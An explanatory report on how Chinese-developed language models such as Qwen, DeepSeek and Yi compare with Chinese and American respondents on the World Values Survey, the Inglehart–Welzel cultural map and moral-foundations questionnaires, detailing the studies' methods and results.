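# Chinese-Developed Language Models on the World Values Survey and Moral Dilemma Tests

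## What do these tests measure, and who are the models and people being compared?

Large language models are computer programs that learn from very large amounts of text and produce text, including answers to questions. Social scientists have spent decades building questionnaires and dilemmas to compare the values of different societies. In the early 2020s, researchers began to put the same questions to language models to see which society's answers theirs resembled. Most of that work tested American models, especially OpenAI's GPT series, and found that they answered much like people in Western countries. Chinese companies now make many of the leading models too. A model counts as Chinese-developed if a company or institute based in China built it, whatever languages it learned from. The natural guess is that such a model would answer more like people in China. The result of testing that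 guess depends on which questionnaire, models and people are used.

### The World Values Survey and its map

The World Values Survey (WVS) covers values and beliefs about religion, family, work, politics and many other topics. Research teams have repeated it in waves since 1981, by now in more than 100 countries. The WVS instructs its interviewers to read every question exactly as written and to explain that no answer is right or wrong. Most studies of language models use wave 7, which ran from 2017 to 2022. A sister project, the European Values Study, puts the same core questions to Europeans, and the merged data from both are called the Integrated Values Surveys (IVS).

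The best-known product of these data is the Inglehart–Welzel map, a chart that places each society on two axes. The axes come from factor analysis, a technique for finding groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together. *China as Number One?* (Zhong and Inglehart, 2024) recounts that an analysis of 43 countries surveyed in 1990 produced two dimensions that accounted for over half of the differences between countries on dozens of questions. The same two dimensions appeared again when later waves added dozens of countries.

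The vertical axis runs from traditional values at the bottom to secular-rational values at the top. People in societies near the bottom stress religion, large families and respect for authority, and they oppose divorce, abortion and homosexuality. The horizontal axis runs from survival values on the left to self-expression values on the right. Survival values put economic and physical security first, while self-expression values include gender equality, environmental protection and tolerance of foreigners and sexual minorities. Inglehart theorized that societies move up and to the right as people grow up in greater security, but that those with a shared religious and cultural heritage stay close together on the map. China belongs to the cluster he called Confucian, with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

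The map uses only ten indicators, which *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) lists as follows. The last column gives the question numbers in wave 7.

| Indicator | What the respondent has to answer | Wave 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | How happy they are, all things together | Q46 |
| Trust | Whether most people deserve trust | Q57 |
| Respect for authority | Whether more of it in future would be good, bad or neither | Q45 |
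| Petitions | Whether they have signed one, might, or never would | Q209 |
| Importance of God | How much God matters in their life | Q164 |
| Homosexuality | How justifiable it is, from 1 to 10 | Q182 |
| Abortion | How justifiable it is, from 1 to 10 | Q184 |
| National pride | How proud they are of their nationality | Q254 |
| Post-materialism | Whether order and stable prices or free speech and a say in government come first | Index |
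| Autonomy | Whether children should learn independence and determination, or obedience and faith | Index |

To place a country on the map, analysts put the ten answers on a common scale and calculate two weighted sums, one for each axis. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) gives the last step of its version as x = 1.81 · PC1 + 0.38 and y = 1.61 · PC2 − 0.01, where PC1 and PC2 are the two sums and the constants fit them to the published map. Analysts place a model the same way, using its ten answers, and measure its similarity to China or the United States by the straight-line distance between their points. Every answer counts toward both sums, with a different weight in each, so changing a single answer, such as the one about homosexuality, can move a model along both axes.

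Some "World Values Survey" results don't come from the map. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared ten Chinese-developed and ten American models with people from both countries, using a different set of wave 7 questions. These questions, numbered 177 to 195, ask how justifiable the respondent finds 19 actions, from dodging a bus fare to the death penalty. Only two of them, on homosexuality and abortion, are also used for the map. Two studies that report different WVS results may therefore have asked almost entirely different questions.

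### Moral foundations

The other questionnaire comes from moral psychology. Moral foundations theory holds that people everywhere start from a few basic moral concerns, and that cultures build different moralities on them. Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023), in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, revised the theory's standard test into the second Moral Foundations Questionnaire, or MFQ-2. It has 36 statements, six for each of these foundations:

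- care, about sparing others emotional and physical harm
- equality, about equal treatment and equal outcomes
- proportionality, about rewards that match merit or contribution
- loyalty, about cooperating with one's own group and competing with others
- authority, about deference to legitimate authorities and traditions
- purity, about avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination

One loyalty item is "I think children should be taught to be loyal to their country." The respondent rates each statement from 1 (does not describe me at all) to 5 (describes me extremely well). The older test combined equality and proportionality into a single foundation, fairness. Atari and colleagues split them because a person can favour pay by merit and still want less inequality. In their data, the two scores correlated weakly, at 0.21 on average.

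The format suits people better than language models. Several statements concern feelings ("It pains me...") or refer to "my country", which a model with no assigned nationality has no obvious way to interpret. The developers also checked whether scores mean the same thing in different populations. Five foundations passed, but purity failed because 39.5 percent of its item intercepts (roughly, the baseline rating a statement receives) differed between populations, above the accepted limit of 25 percent. National comparisons on purity therefore deserve less weight than those on care or loyalty.

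### From the trolley to the Moral Machine

Questionnaires collect general opinions, while dilemmas force a choice. In the classic trolley problem, which the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson made famous, a runaway train will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* describes such cases as a conflict between utilitarian thinking, in which the right act is the one that brings the greatest well-being to the greatest number, and deontological thinking, in which an act is right or wrong by its own nature.

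The Moral Machine, an online experiment that Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018, replaced the train with a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car must hit one of two groups, and the participant picks which group to spare. Changing who is in each group shows which traits sway people. For example, a choice between a boy and an elderly man tests the effect of age, and a choice between an executive and a homeless person tests the effect of social status. The experiment collected about 40 million choices from 233 countries and territories.

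Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, turned this material into a test for models. They vary species, gender, fitness, status, age and the number of lives. For each, they record the percentage of cases in which the model spares the default side, such as humans over pets, more lives over fewer, or the young over the old. These six percentages form the model's moral profile. Models tend to avoid answering such questions, so the researchers write the start of the answer, up to "it should save...", and let the model finish. They present each pair in both orders, so 460 scenarios in 107 languages produce 98,440 prompts. They used Google Translate for the non-English versions and had people check a subset.

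### The models

Five model families appear repeatedly. Model names usually include a size, such as 7B for 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

- Qwen comes from Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, and is the family researchers test most. Jin and colleagues ran Qwen 2 (7B and 72B), Nguyen and Ahmad ran Qwen2.5 (1.5B, 3B and 7B), and Haslett and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Qwen3-235B-A22B.
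- DeepSeek comes from the company of the same name, which made headlines in early 2025 by training leading models at a fraction of American costs. Haslett and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat and DeepSeek-V3.
- GLM comes from Zhipu AI, a Beijing company that now also uses the name Z.ai. The version in Haslett's comparison is GLM-4-Plus.
- Baichuan comes from a start-up also called Baichuan, which turned towards medical models in 2025. Studies mostly have Baichuan2-13B-Chat, from 2023. (Haslett and colleagues list it under Baidu, which is a slip.)
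- Yi comes from 01.AI, the start-up of the investor Kai-Fu Lee, which stepped back from training very large models in 2025. Yi-6B and Yi-34B-Chat also date from 2023.

Haslett's ten models also include Baidu's Ernie 4.5 and two Kimi models from Moonshot. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu have all released newer generations than the ones in these comparisons. The evidence on Baichuan and Yi is even older, so it is a poor guide to what a Chinese developer would release today. A 1.5B model can run on a laptop and sometimes barely follows the instructions, so its answers are weak evidence about the 235B model in the same family.

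### The Chinese respondents

The Center for Public Opinion Research at Shanghai Jiao Tong University ran the Chinese survey for wave 7 in 2018. According to the World Database of Happiness entry *European/World Values Survey (2021)*, the sample was 3,036 adults, selected by multi-stage probability sampling and given computer-assisted interviews in person. Haslett and colleagues use the 2,808 who answered all 19 "justifiable" items, along with 2,357 Americans.

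This is a good sample by the standards of the field, but Chinese surveys described as national can leave out parts of the country. Pew Research Center's *Appendix C* (2023) shows that another large survey, the Chinese General Social Survey, left out Hainan, Tibet and Xinjiang in 2018, and that its 2021 round covered provinces with only 70 percent of the country's adults.

The World Values Survey (2023) variable list for China omits about three dozen opinion questions, so the survey has no Chinese answers to them. They include questions about confidence in the United Nations and other international bodies (within Q82–90), crime in the neighbourhood (within Q132–141), the fairness of elections (within Q224–234) and self-placement on the left–right political scale (Q240). The list has all ten map indicators and all 19 "justifiable" items, so the gaps don't affect the main comparisons. But researchers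 can't use this survey to check whether a model's views on elections match those of people in China.

The MFQ-2 sample is smaller. In January 2021 the survey firm Qualtrics recruited 517 people in China and 515 Americans from its panels, matching each group to its country's population by age, gender and education. The Chinese participants answered a Mandarin draft of 71 statements, later cut to the final 36. Atari and colleagues tested whether scores on the finished questionnaire are comparable across 19 populations, but China was not among them, so comparability for China is an assumption. The Moral Machine's Chinese participants were volunteers who found its website, and they were not sampled to represent the country.

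On some items, Chinese respondents answer much as secular Europeans do. Zhong and Inglehart report that 3 percent of them call God very important in their lives, compared with 11 percent in Protestant Europe and 25 percent in the English-speaking countries. Some 64 percent agree that most people can be trusted, compared with 58 percent in Protestant Europe. On other items the gap is wide. Half of Chinese respondents hold materialist values, compared with 20 percent in the English-speaking countries, and 49 percent have signed or might sign a petition, compared with 93 percent. A low rating for the importance of God therefore doesn't show that a model's values are Western, and the informative items are those on which Chinese and Western respondents differ.

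The averages also hide differences between groups. In the same volume, John James Kennedy finds that younger, better-educated and richer Chinese people are more accepting of homosexuality and divorce, and that acceptance has grown over three decades, although support for certain traditional values rose again in 2018. Yu Yan finds a similar split between generations on post-materialism, with the overall rise slowing in recent years. A model could therefore be far from the Chinese average and still answer much like a young graduate in Shanghai. The averages also change over time. The share of people with religious beliefs rose from 5 percent in 1990 to 16 percent in 2018. The human benchmark is itself ageing, because the comparisons of 2025 and 2026 set new models against interviews from 2018.

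### From questionnaire to prompt

The item on homosexuality shows how the translation works. Our World in Data's *Share of people who think homosexuality is never or rarely justified* (2025) reproduces the version for people, in which the interviewer hands the respondent a card with a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), names the subject, and asks where on the scale the respondent's view falls.

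Haslett and colleagues first give the model a standing instruction, which describes a global study of what people value and ends with "Respond only with a number from 1 to 10." They then add a persona prompt, such as "You are a Chinese national" or its American counterpart, or leave the persona out. The question comes last and names the scale and the item. The whole text is in either English or Chinese. The three persona options and two languages make six conditions. Because a model's output varies by chance, the researchers ask each question 20 times in each condition and average the answers. The 19 WVS items therefore take 2,280 requests per model.

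They then rescale each respondent's ratings, human or model, by subtracting that respondent's own average and dividing by their own spread. They compute cosine similarity on the rescaled ratings. For two answer profiles a and b, this is Σaᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² · √Σbᵢ²), which runs from −1 (opposite) to 1 (same pattern). After the rescaling, it equals an ordinary correlation. It reflects which actions a respondent finds worse than others, not the general level of the ratings, so a model that rated everything twice as justifiable as Chinese people do could still match them perfectly. That model would land elsewhere on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which uses the levels.

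When the prompt gave no persona, five of the 20 models, including DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat and Ernie 4.5, declined at least one WVS item in all 20 runs, so the researchers had to exclude them. When the prompt included a nationality, they had to exclude only three. The persona therefore changes which models are compared as well as how they answer.

Research groups also word their prompts differently. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) tell the model by default that it is "an average human being", with nine variants such as "typical person" and "world citizen". Nguyen and Ahmad expand this to 30 wordings in three tones. Taken literally, "an average human being" calls for an estimate of what people in general think, and most people live outside the West. A Western answer could as easily be a mistaken estimate as a sign of the model's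 own leaning. Haslett's version without a persona leaves the speaker's identity up to the model.

### Resembling, differing, imitating

Discussions of "Chinese values" in these models often conflate three questions: whether a model resembles Chinese respondents, whether it differs from Western models, and whether it is closer to Chinese respondents than Western models are. Only the second can be answered without human data. A model resembles Chinese respondents if its answers are closer to theirs than to those of, say, Americans. Suppose Chinese people average 3 on a ten-point item and Americans average 6. If a Western model answers 9 and a Chinese-developed model answers 7, the models differ, and the Chinese-developed one is closer to the Chinese average than the Western one is, but its answer is still nearer to the American average.

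Imitation depends on what the model knows about a country and can act out on request. Tao and colleagues told OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer as someone born and living in each of 107 countries and territories, and its average distance from the real respondents on the map fell from 2.42 to 1.57. For Jordan it fell from 4.10 to 0.36. An American model can evidently imitate a Jordanian well even though its unprompted answers are close to Finland's. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a Western default that naming a country reduces but doesn't remove. The instruction can also increase the distance. It rose from 2.40 to 3.94 when GPT-4o was asked to answer as a person from Taiwan, and from 0.20 to 2.43 when it was asked to answer as a Finn, so a poor imitation doesn't prove that the default answers were far off.

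## Where do Chinese-developed models fall on the Inglehart–Welzel map?

In the studies that place them on the map, Chinese-developed models mostly fall on the self-expression side, among the American models and well to the right of China. Their positions vary much more on the vertical axis, where two models from the same company can be several units apart. The most detailed coordinates cover only four models, all small. The newer models appear in an investigation by The Economist.

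### From ten answers to a point

In a 2024 PNAS Nexus study, Tao and colleagues devised the procedure that later studies copy. They rebuilt the map from 393,536 sets of answers to the Integrated Values Surveys, given between 2005 and 2022. They standardised the answers so that a ten-point question would not outweigh one with two options, and then ran a principal component analysis. This finds the weighted sum of the ten answers that varies most between respondents, then a second sum that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. Finally, they used varimax rotation to turn the two axes so that, as far as the data allow, each question counts heavily toward one axis and lightly toward the other. A country's point is the average of its respondents' points over its survey years.

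A model goes onto this finished map without changing it. Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, write out the steps as equations. In words, the researcher does the following:

1. Ask the model the ten questions and turn each answer into a number, using the survey's own codes.
2. Subtract the human average for that question and divide by the human standard deviation. If people average 4 on a question with a standard deviation of 3, an answer of 10 becomes (10 − 4)/3 = 2.
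3. Multiply the ten results by the weights from the human data and add them up, once for each axis. This gives PC1 and PC2.
4. Rescale to the published map, with x = 1.81 · PC1 + 0.38 and y = 1.61 · PC2 − 0.01.
5. Repeat with other wordings of the prompt and average the points.

A model that gave the average human answer to all ten questions would have a PC1 and PC2 of zero, which puts it at (0.38, −0.01), close to the centre of the map. Qwen2.5-7B's position of (3.38, −0.60) corresponds to a PC1 of about 1.66 and a PC2 of about −0.37, so its answers lean strongly toward self-expression and slightly toward tradition. Because the calculation is linear, averaging the answers before projecting them would give the same point as projecting each set of answers and averaging the results, provided the model answered every question each time.

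In Tao's data, the two axes account for only 39 percent of the variation between individual respondents. Two models can therefore fall on the same point on the map and still answer several of the ten questions differently.

Tao and colleagues applied the method only to five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. GPT-4o landed closest to Finland, GPT-4-turbo to the Netherlands and GPT-3.5-turbo to Sweden. All five leaned toward self-expression to a similar degree. They varied more on the vertical axis, with no trend from older to newer versions. Eren and colleagues did the same with five American models whose weights anyone can download: Llama 3.3, Llama 4, Gemma 3 and two sizes of GPT-OSS. These also clustered on the self-expression side, so the pattern was not limited to OpenAI's closed models. Because both studies tested only American models, neither could show whether the pattern was limited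 to American developers.

Some researchers calculate the coordinates differently. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) assigns each question to only one axis and takes an unweighted average of the standardised answers. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the model scenarios instead of the survey questions and converts the probability of each answer to the survey's scale. A coordinate of 2 in one study may not be equivalent to a 2 in another, so it is safest to compare models within a single study.

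### Qwen and Yi

In 2026, Nguyen and Ahmad extended the method beyond American models. They compared twelve models, including three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and 01.AI's Yi-6B, with the 88 countries that had complete data on all ten questions. All the prompts were in English. The table gives the positions under their neutral prompts, averaged over ten wordings. The last column gives the straight-line distance to GPT-4o, calculated from the coordinates.

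| Model | Developer | x (self-expression) | y (secular-rational) | Distance to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B | 01.AI | 3.28 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Alibaba | 3.38 | −0.60 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Alibaba | 2.72 | 3.77 | 3.71 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Alibaba | 1.81 | 3.96 | 4.21 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 3.66 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Phi3-Mini | Microsoft | 3.00 | −1.16 | 1.49 |
| Mistral-7B | Mistral | 3.66 | −1.51 | 1.69 |
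| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 1.28 | 0.39 | 2.39 |
| GPT-4o-mini | OpenAI | 6.05 | −1.72 | 3.05 |
| Gemma2-2B | Google | 0.88 | 2.11 | 3.38 |

All ten models are on the self-expression side. The two closest to GPT-4o are the Chinese-developed Yi-6B and Qwen2.5-7B, while OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini is more than three units away. Yi-6B is also within 0.1 of (3.35, 0.50), the average position Tao and colleagues found for the GPT models. That match is partly luck, because Yi-6B gave the least stable answers of the twelve models.

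The four Chinese-developed models average 1.92 on the vertical axis, where higher scores are more secular, and the six Western models average −0.29. Almost all of this gap comes from the two smallest Qwen models, which score so high that they lie off the top of the chart on which Nguyen and Ahmad plot the 88 countries. Yi-6B and Qwen2.5-7B average about zero, close to the Western group, so the gap doesn't show that Chinese developers generally produce more secular models. On the horizontal axis, the Chinese-developed and Western groups are almost level, at 2.80 and 3.09.

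Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B come from the same company and generation, but they are 4.8 units apart, almost entirely along the vertical traditional–secular axis. Size may be part of the reason, since Google's Gemma2-2B, another very small model, is also high on the secular axis. But Microsoft's Phi3-Mini is not much bigger than Qwen2.5-3B, and it falls on the traditional side. With so few models, it's hard to separate the effect of size from other differences between them.

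The gap of 0.83 between Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o is too small to interpret, because changing only the tone of the prompt moved Mistral-7B by 2.41 units. The finding that all ten models fall on the same side of the map is more reliable than their order on that side.

Two of the twelve models have no position on the map because they refused to answer some of the questions. Meta's Llama3.1-8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT-7B, an Arabic-language model from a Saudi-Chinese collaboration, refused the question on national pride. GLM, Baichuan and the DeepSeek models have no position either, because Nguyen and Ahmad did not test them.

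### How far the models are from China

Nguyen and Ahmad's tables give coordinates for the models but not for the countries, so they can't be used to calculate exact distances to China or the United States. *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (2025) shows roughly where China is. It translates map positions into words for use in prompts and describes China as "little survival values, moderately secular", which puts it slightly left of the centre and some way above it.

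AceGPT-7B provides a second clue to where East Asia falls on Nguyen and Ahmad's own scale. As an illustration, they filled in the model's missing answer with the midpoint of the answer scale, which put it at about (0.5, 1.5). They don't treat this as AceGPT's real position, but the nearest countries were in East Asia and Eastern Europe, so the point can serve as a rough stand-in for East Asia.

From there, Qwen2.5-7B is about 3.6 units away and GPT-4o about 3.4. Yi-6B is 2.9 away, Qwen2.5-1.5B 3.2 and Qwen2.5-3B 2.8. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma2-2B are closer, at 1.4 and 0.7. If China lies further to the left, as the verbal description suggests, all of these distances are larger.

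China's exact location on the map makes little difference to which model is closest to it. If its horizontal coordinate is at most 1 and its vertical coordinate is between 0 and 2.6, the top of the chart, the closest of the ten models is always Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemma2-2B, both of which are American. This doesn't make either model Chinese in outlook. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is fairly near the middle of the map, so it is not very far from any country.

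The United States is low on the map for a Western country because Americans, though on the self-expression side, are more religious and prouder of their country than people in most rich societies. Qwen2.5-7B is far to the right and slightly below the centre, which makes it closer to the United States than to China on both axes. Yi-6B is probably closer to the United States too, because its horizontal distance from China is so large. The two small Qwen models are far from both countries, and it is unclear which is closer. They lean toward self-expression, as Americans do, but they are so secular that China is nearer to them on the vertical axis.

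### Secular like China, but not like China

Yi-6B's vertical score of 0.53 puts it on the secular side of the map, as China is, but it is around three units from China on the horizontal axis. Even if their vertical scores were identical, the straight-line distance between them would still be around three units.

The axes can come apart like this because they depend mostly on different questions. The vertical axis draws on the importance of God, abortion, national pride, respect for authority and whether children should learn obedience or independence. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* lists the questions behind the horizontal axis:

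- whether security comes before free speech and a say in government
- how happy the respondent is
- whether homosexuality is justifiable
- whether the respondent would sign a petition
- whether most people deserve trust

Most Chinese respondents attach little importance to God, which moves China up the map. But half hold materialist values, and about half have never signed a petition and never would, which moves China to the left. High trust moves it back toward the right, leaving it near the centre line. A language model can rate God as equally unimportant and still land far to the right if it ranks free speech first, answers that it would sign a petition and rates homosexuality as always justifiable.

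GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-7B gave homosexuality the maximum score of 10 under every wording that produced a usable answer. A country would average 10 only if every person in it chose 10.

The comparison is weakened by the fact that a country's point averages the answers of people who disagree with one another, while a model usually gives the same answer every time. On the trust question, 64 percent of Chinese respondents say that most people can be trusted. A model that always gave this majority answer would score as though 100 percent of Chinese people agreed. It would land to the right of China on that question even though it had answered like a typical Chinese person. On petitions or homosexuality, the same effect could move a model in either direction, depending on which answer it repeats.

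A model's distance from a country reflects both a difference in values and the difference between one consistent respondent and a population. This applies to Chinese-developed and American models alike. The second difference helps to explain why several of them lie outside the range of real countries, but it can't explain why they so consistently land too far toward self-expression. A model that always gave the most common Chinese answer would err in both directions. It would land to the right of China, toward self-expression, on trust, but to the left on post-materialism, where half of the respondents are materialists and the rest are not.

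The method used can exaggerate the distances further. Tao and colleagues fitted their map to individual people's answers, whereas Nguyen and Ahmad used country averages, which vary much less. If the standard deviation in the second step is calculated from country averages, it is smaller, so the same answer counts as more extreme. This may partly explain why GPT-4o-mini scores 6.05 for self-expression and two Qwen models fall above the top of the chart.

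### The Economist's 25 models

The newest Chinese-developed models on the map come from The Economist, which published "AI models' values are very different from most people's" on 25 June 2026. Its journalists put World Values Survey questions to 25 leading models and plotted the answers on the two axes. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz (2026), in *AI Worldviews*, picks out several pairs from the resulting chart:

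- Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash is next to Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and these two are the furthest of all toward self-expression.
- DeepSeek R1 is almost on top of GPT-4o.
- DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash are at opposite ends of the range between traditional and secular values.

Qwen 3.6 Flash has the most striking position of these. China is slightly on the survival side of the horizontal axis, so this Alibaba model is further from Chinese respondents on that axis than nearly all the American models are. It is also much newer and more capable than the Qwen2.5 versions that Nguyen and Ahmad ran on their own machines, so the self-expression lean of Chinese-developed models is harder to dismiss as a quirk of small, old ones.

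DeepSeek R1's position supports the same conclusion. In Tao's data, GPT-4o was closest to Finland and 2.40 units from Taiwan, a Chinese-speaking society in the same Confucian cluster as China. If The Economist's map places GPT-4o similarly, R1 answers more like people in northern Europe than people in Taiwan. Tunguz gives relative positions without coordinates, so R1's distance from China is unknown.

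R1 and V4 Flash are far apart on the map's traditional–secular axis even though DeepSeek developed both, and the same pattern appeared with Qwen2.5. A statement such as "DeepSeek is secular" is therefore unclear unless it names the version.

American models vary as well. Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026), a blog post that quotes the article at length, describes most of the 25 models as more secular and more inclined to self-expression than the countries that share their corner of the map. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is the exception because it scores high on self-expression but is more traditional than nearly all countries. Neither the American nor the Chinese models form a group on the vertical axis, but nearly all of them lean toward self-expression.

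### DeepSeek on American voter questions

The Economist also gave the models questions from the VOTER Survey, a regular poll of the American electorate, and adapted a method by the political scientist Lee Drutman to score each model on economic and social issues. Most models leaned left, at least in English, and scored far closer to Joe Biden's 2020 voters than to Donald Trump's. According to the passages that Why Evolution Is True quotes, DeepSeek V3.2 was the only socially conservative model of the 25 and the only one that did not favour affirmative action for women and minorities.

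This is the only result in the investigation that sets a Chinese-developed model apart from all the Western ones, including Grok, which was as liberal as the rest on social issues. The evidence that it reflects Chinese values is weak. The scale measures distance between American voters and includes no Chinese respondents. A model could score as conservative because it shares the views of people in China, because it shares those of American conservatives, or because it applies a general rule about equal treatment to an American policy. Other Chinese-developed models in the test did not score the same way.

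DeepSeek's other answers do not fit the American conservative pattern either. A DeepSeek model disagreed outright that people who become very rich usually deserve their success, citing inherited fortunes. Claude partly disagreed, ChatGPT partly agreed and Grok mostly agreed, which put DeepSeek furthest to the left of the four. All four models gave similar answers on same-sex marriage. The Inglehart–Welzel map uses a similar question about homosexuality, so models that sit together on its self-expression side would be expected to agree on this issue.

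The four models differed widely on whether Taiwan is a sovereign, independent country, and DeepSeek strongly disagreed that it is. None of the map's ten questions concerns Taiwan or any other territorial dispute, so a model could follow Beijing's position on all such disputes and still land next to GPT-4o.

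## On questions of right and wrong, are their answers closer to Chinese or to American respondents?

Chinese-developed models answer more like American respondents than like Chinese respondents on both questionnaires that allow a direct comparison. The gap is large on the 19 World Values Survey items that ask whether an action is justifiable. It is smaller on the 36 statements of the MFQ-2, and part of it may arise because Chinese participants agree with one another less than Americans do. Both results come from the December 2025 study by Haslett and colleagues.

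### Which models the results cover

The ten American models are Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 from Anthropic; Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash from Google; GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from OpenAI; and Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick from Meta. The table lists the ten Chinese-developed models. The MFQ-2 results cover all 20 models, but some models refused certain WVS items in every run. The table's last two columns show which Chinese-developed models are in the WVS results when the prompt assigns a nationality and when it doesn't.

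| Model | Developer | WVS, no nationality | WVS, with nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2-13B-Chat | Baichuan | yes | yes |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat | DeepSeek | no | no |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | yes | yes |
| Ernie-4.5-300B-A47B | Baidu | no | yes |
| GLM-4-Plus | Zhipu AI | yes | yes |
| Kimi 1.5 | Moonshot | yes | yes |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | yes | yes |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Alibaba | yes | yes |
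| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Alibaba | yes | yes |
| Yi-34B-Chat | 01.AI | yes | no |

Claude Opus 4, GPT-4 and GPT-4o also refused some items when the prompt gave them no nationality, which leaves eight Chinese-developed and seven American models in the main WVS comparison. Yi-34B-Chat was the only model that dropped out when given a nationality but not otherwise. DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat and GPT-4 dropped out in both cases, so the study's summary that all 20 models respond more like Americans applies to at most 18 of them on the WVS.

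These refusals could distort the comparison. Abortion was one of the items that models declined to rate, and a model that avoids such topics may differ from the others on exactly those topics. Haslett and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated their analysis of individual items on the 17 models that answered with a nationality, so the distortion is probably small.

The main results compare Chinese respondents with each model's answers to Chinese prompts, and American respondents with its answers to English prompts. English-only prompting therefore doesn't explain the models' lean toward American answers. If prompting in Chinese moves a model's answers closer to those of Chinese respondents, the comparison already includes that effect.

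### What the similarity score compares

To see how the score works, suppose a model, an American respondent and a Chinese respondent each rate four actions from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). The ratings are invented, and the numbers in brackets are the same ratings standardised by each rater's own average and spread.

| Action | Model | American | Chinese respondent |
|---|---|---|---|
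| Divorce | 9 (1.00) | 6 (1.21) | 4 (1.34) |
| Homosexuality | 9 (1.00) | 5 (0.73) | 2 (−0.45) |
| Corporal punishment | 1 (−1.00) | 2 (−0.73) | 3 (0.45) |
| Terrorism | 1 (−1.00) | 1 (−1.21) | 1 (−1.34) |

The similarity score for two respondents is the average, across actions, of the product of their standardised ratings. The score is (1.21 + 0.73 + 0.73 + 1.21)/4 = 0.97 for the model and the American respondent, and (1.34 − 0.45 − 0.45 + 1.34)/4 = 0.45 for the model and the Chinese respondent. The model and the Chinese respondent agree about divorce and terrorism, but the Chinese respondent rates corporal punishment as more acceptable than homosexuality, while the model rates it as less acceptable.

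Suppose a second model gives milder ratings of 5, 5, 3 and 3. Its standardised ratings are again 1, 1, −1 and −1, so it gets the same two scores. The measure therefore compares only respondents' priorities, and ignores both the general level of their ratings and how strongly they separate good from bad.

The result therefore complements the Inglehart–Welzel map, where extreme ratings can put a model outside the range of real countries. If the models still lean toward Americans here, it must be because of which actions they rate higher than others. However, a model with a high similarity to Americans could still rate homosexuality or divorce as far more acceptable than they do.

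### A large gap between nationalities, a small one between developers

Haslett and colleagues calculated a score for every pairing of a person with a model. On the WVS, 5,165 people and 15 models make about 77,000 pairs. They then used linear regression to estimate how the score depends on the person's nationality and the country where the model's developer is based.

On the WVS, the models' similarity to Chinese respondents was 0.30 lower than their similarity to Americans, averaged across the two groups of models. The gap was about 0.315 for the American models and 0.285 for the Chinese-developed ones, a difference of only 0.03, or about a tenth.

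On the MFQ-2, the gap between nationalities was about 0.175. The developer's country made no detectable difference unless the prompts assigned a nationality, and then the difference was very small. Prompting in Chinese or telling the model that it was Chinese narrowed the gap slightly on both questionnaires.

When the models were given a nationality, their similarity to an individual person averaged 0.43 on the WVS and 0.21 on the MFQ-2. If the level was about the same without a nationality, the gaps between the two countries imply WVS scores of roughly 0.6 with Americans and 0.3 with Chinese respondents, and MFQ-2 scores of roughly 0.3 and 0.1. The models' moral priorities thus overlap to some extent with Chinese people's, and more on the WVS, where hardly anyone in either country is likely to defend terrorism. The models are closer to Americans, but even that similarity is low on the MFQ-2,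 so they do not answer like a typical American.

The effect of the developer's country on the WVS is statistically significant, but this is weak evidence about Chinese-developed models in general. The regression treats the 77,000 pairs as separate observations, although they all involve the same 15 models. With eight models in one group and seven in the other, replacing two or three could easily erase or double a difference of 0.03. The gap between nationalities is ten times as large and appears for every model in the comparison, so it doesn't depend on the choice of models in the same way.

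### The questions behind the gap

To find out which items produced the gap, the researchers left out one WVS question at a time and calculated the similarities again. If leaving out a question brings the models closer to Chinese respondents relative to Americans, that question contributed to the American lean. This analysis puts the starting gap at 0.278, slightly below the 0.30 of the main regression. Six questions reduced it:

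| Action left out | Gap shrinks by | Chinese respondents' view, compared with Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality (Q182) | 0.028 | less justifiable |
| Corporal punishment (Q190) | 0.025 | more justifiable |
| Casual sex (Q193) | 0.019 | less justifiable |
| Wrongly claiming government benefits (Q177) | 0.018 | more justifiable |
| Abortion (Q184) | 0.008 | less justifiable |
| Divorce (Q185) | 0.007 | less justifiable |

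The models' answers were closer to those of American respondents on all six questions. Four of these concern sex and family life, and the models' answers there fit the self-expression values they show on the map. Another concerns wrongly claimed benefits. Condemning benefit fraud is not a particularly liberal position, so calling the models liberal only partly describes how they differ from Chinese respondents.

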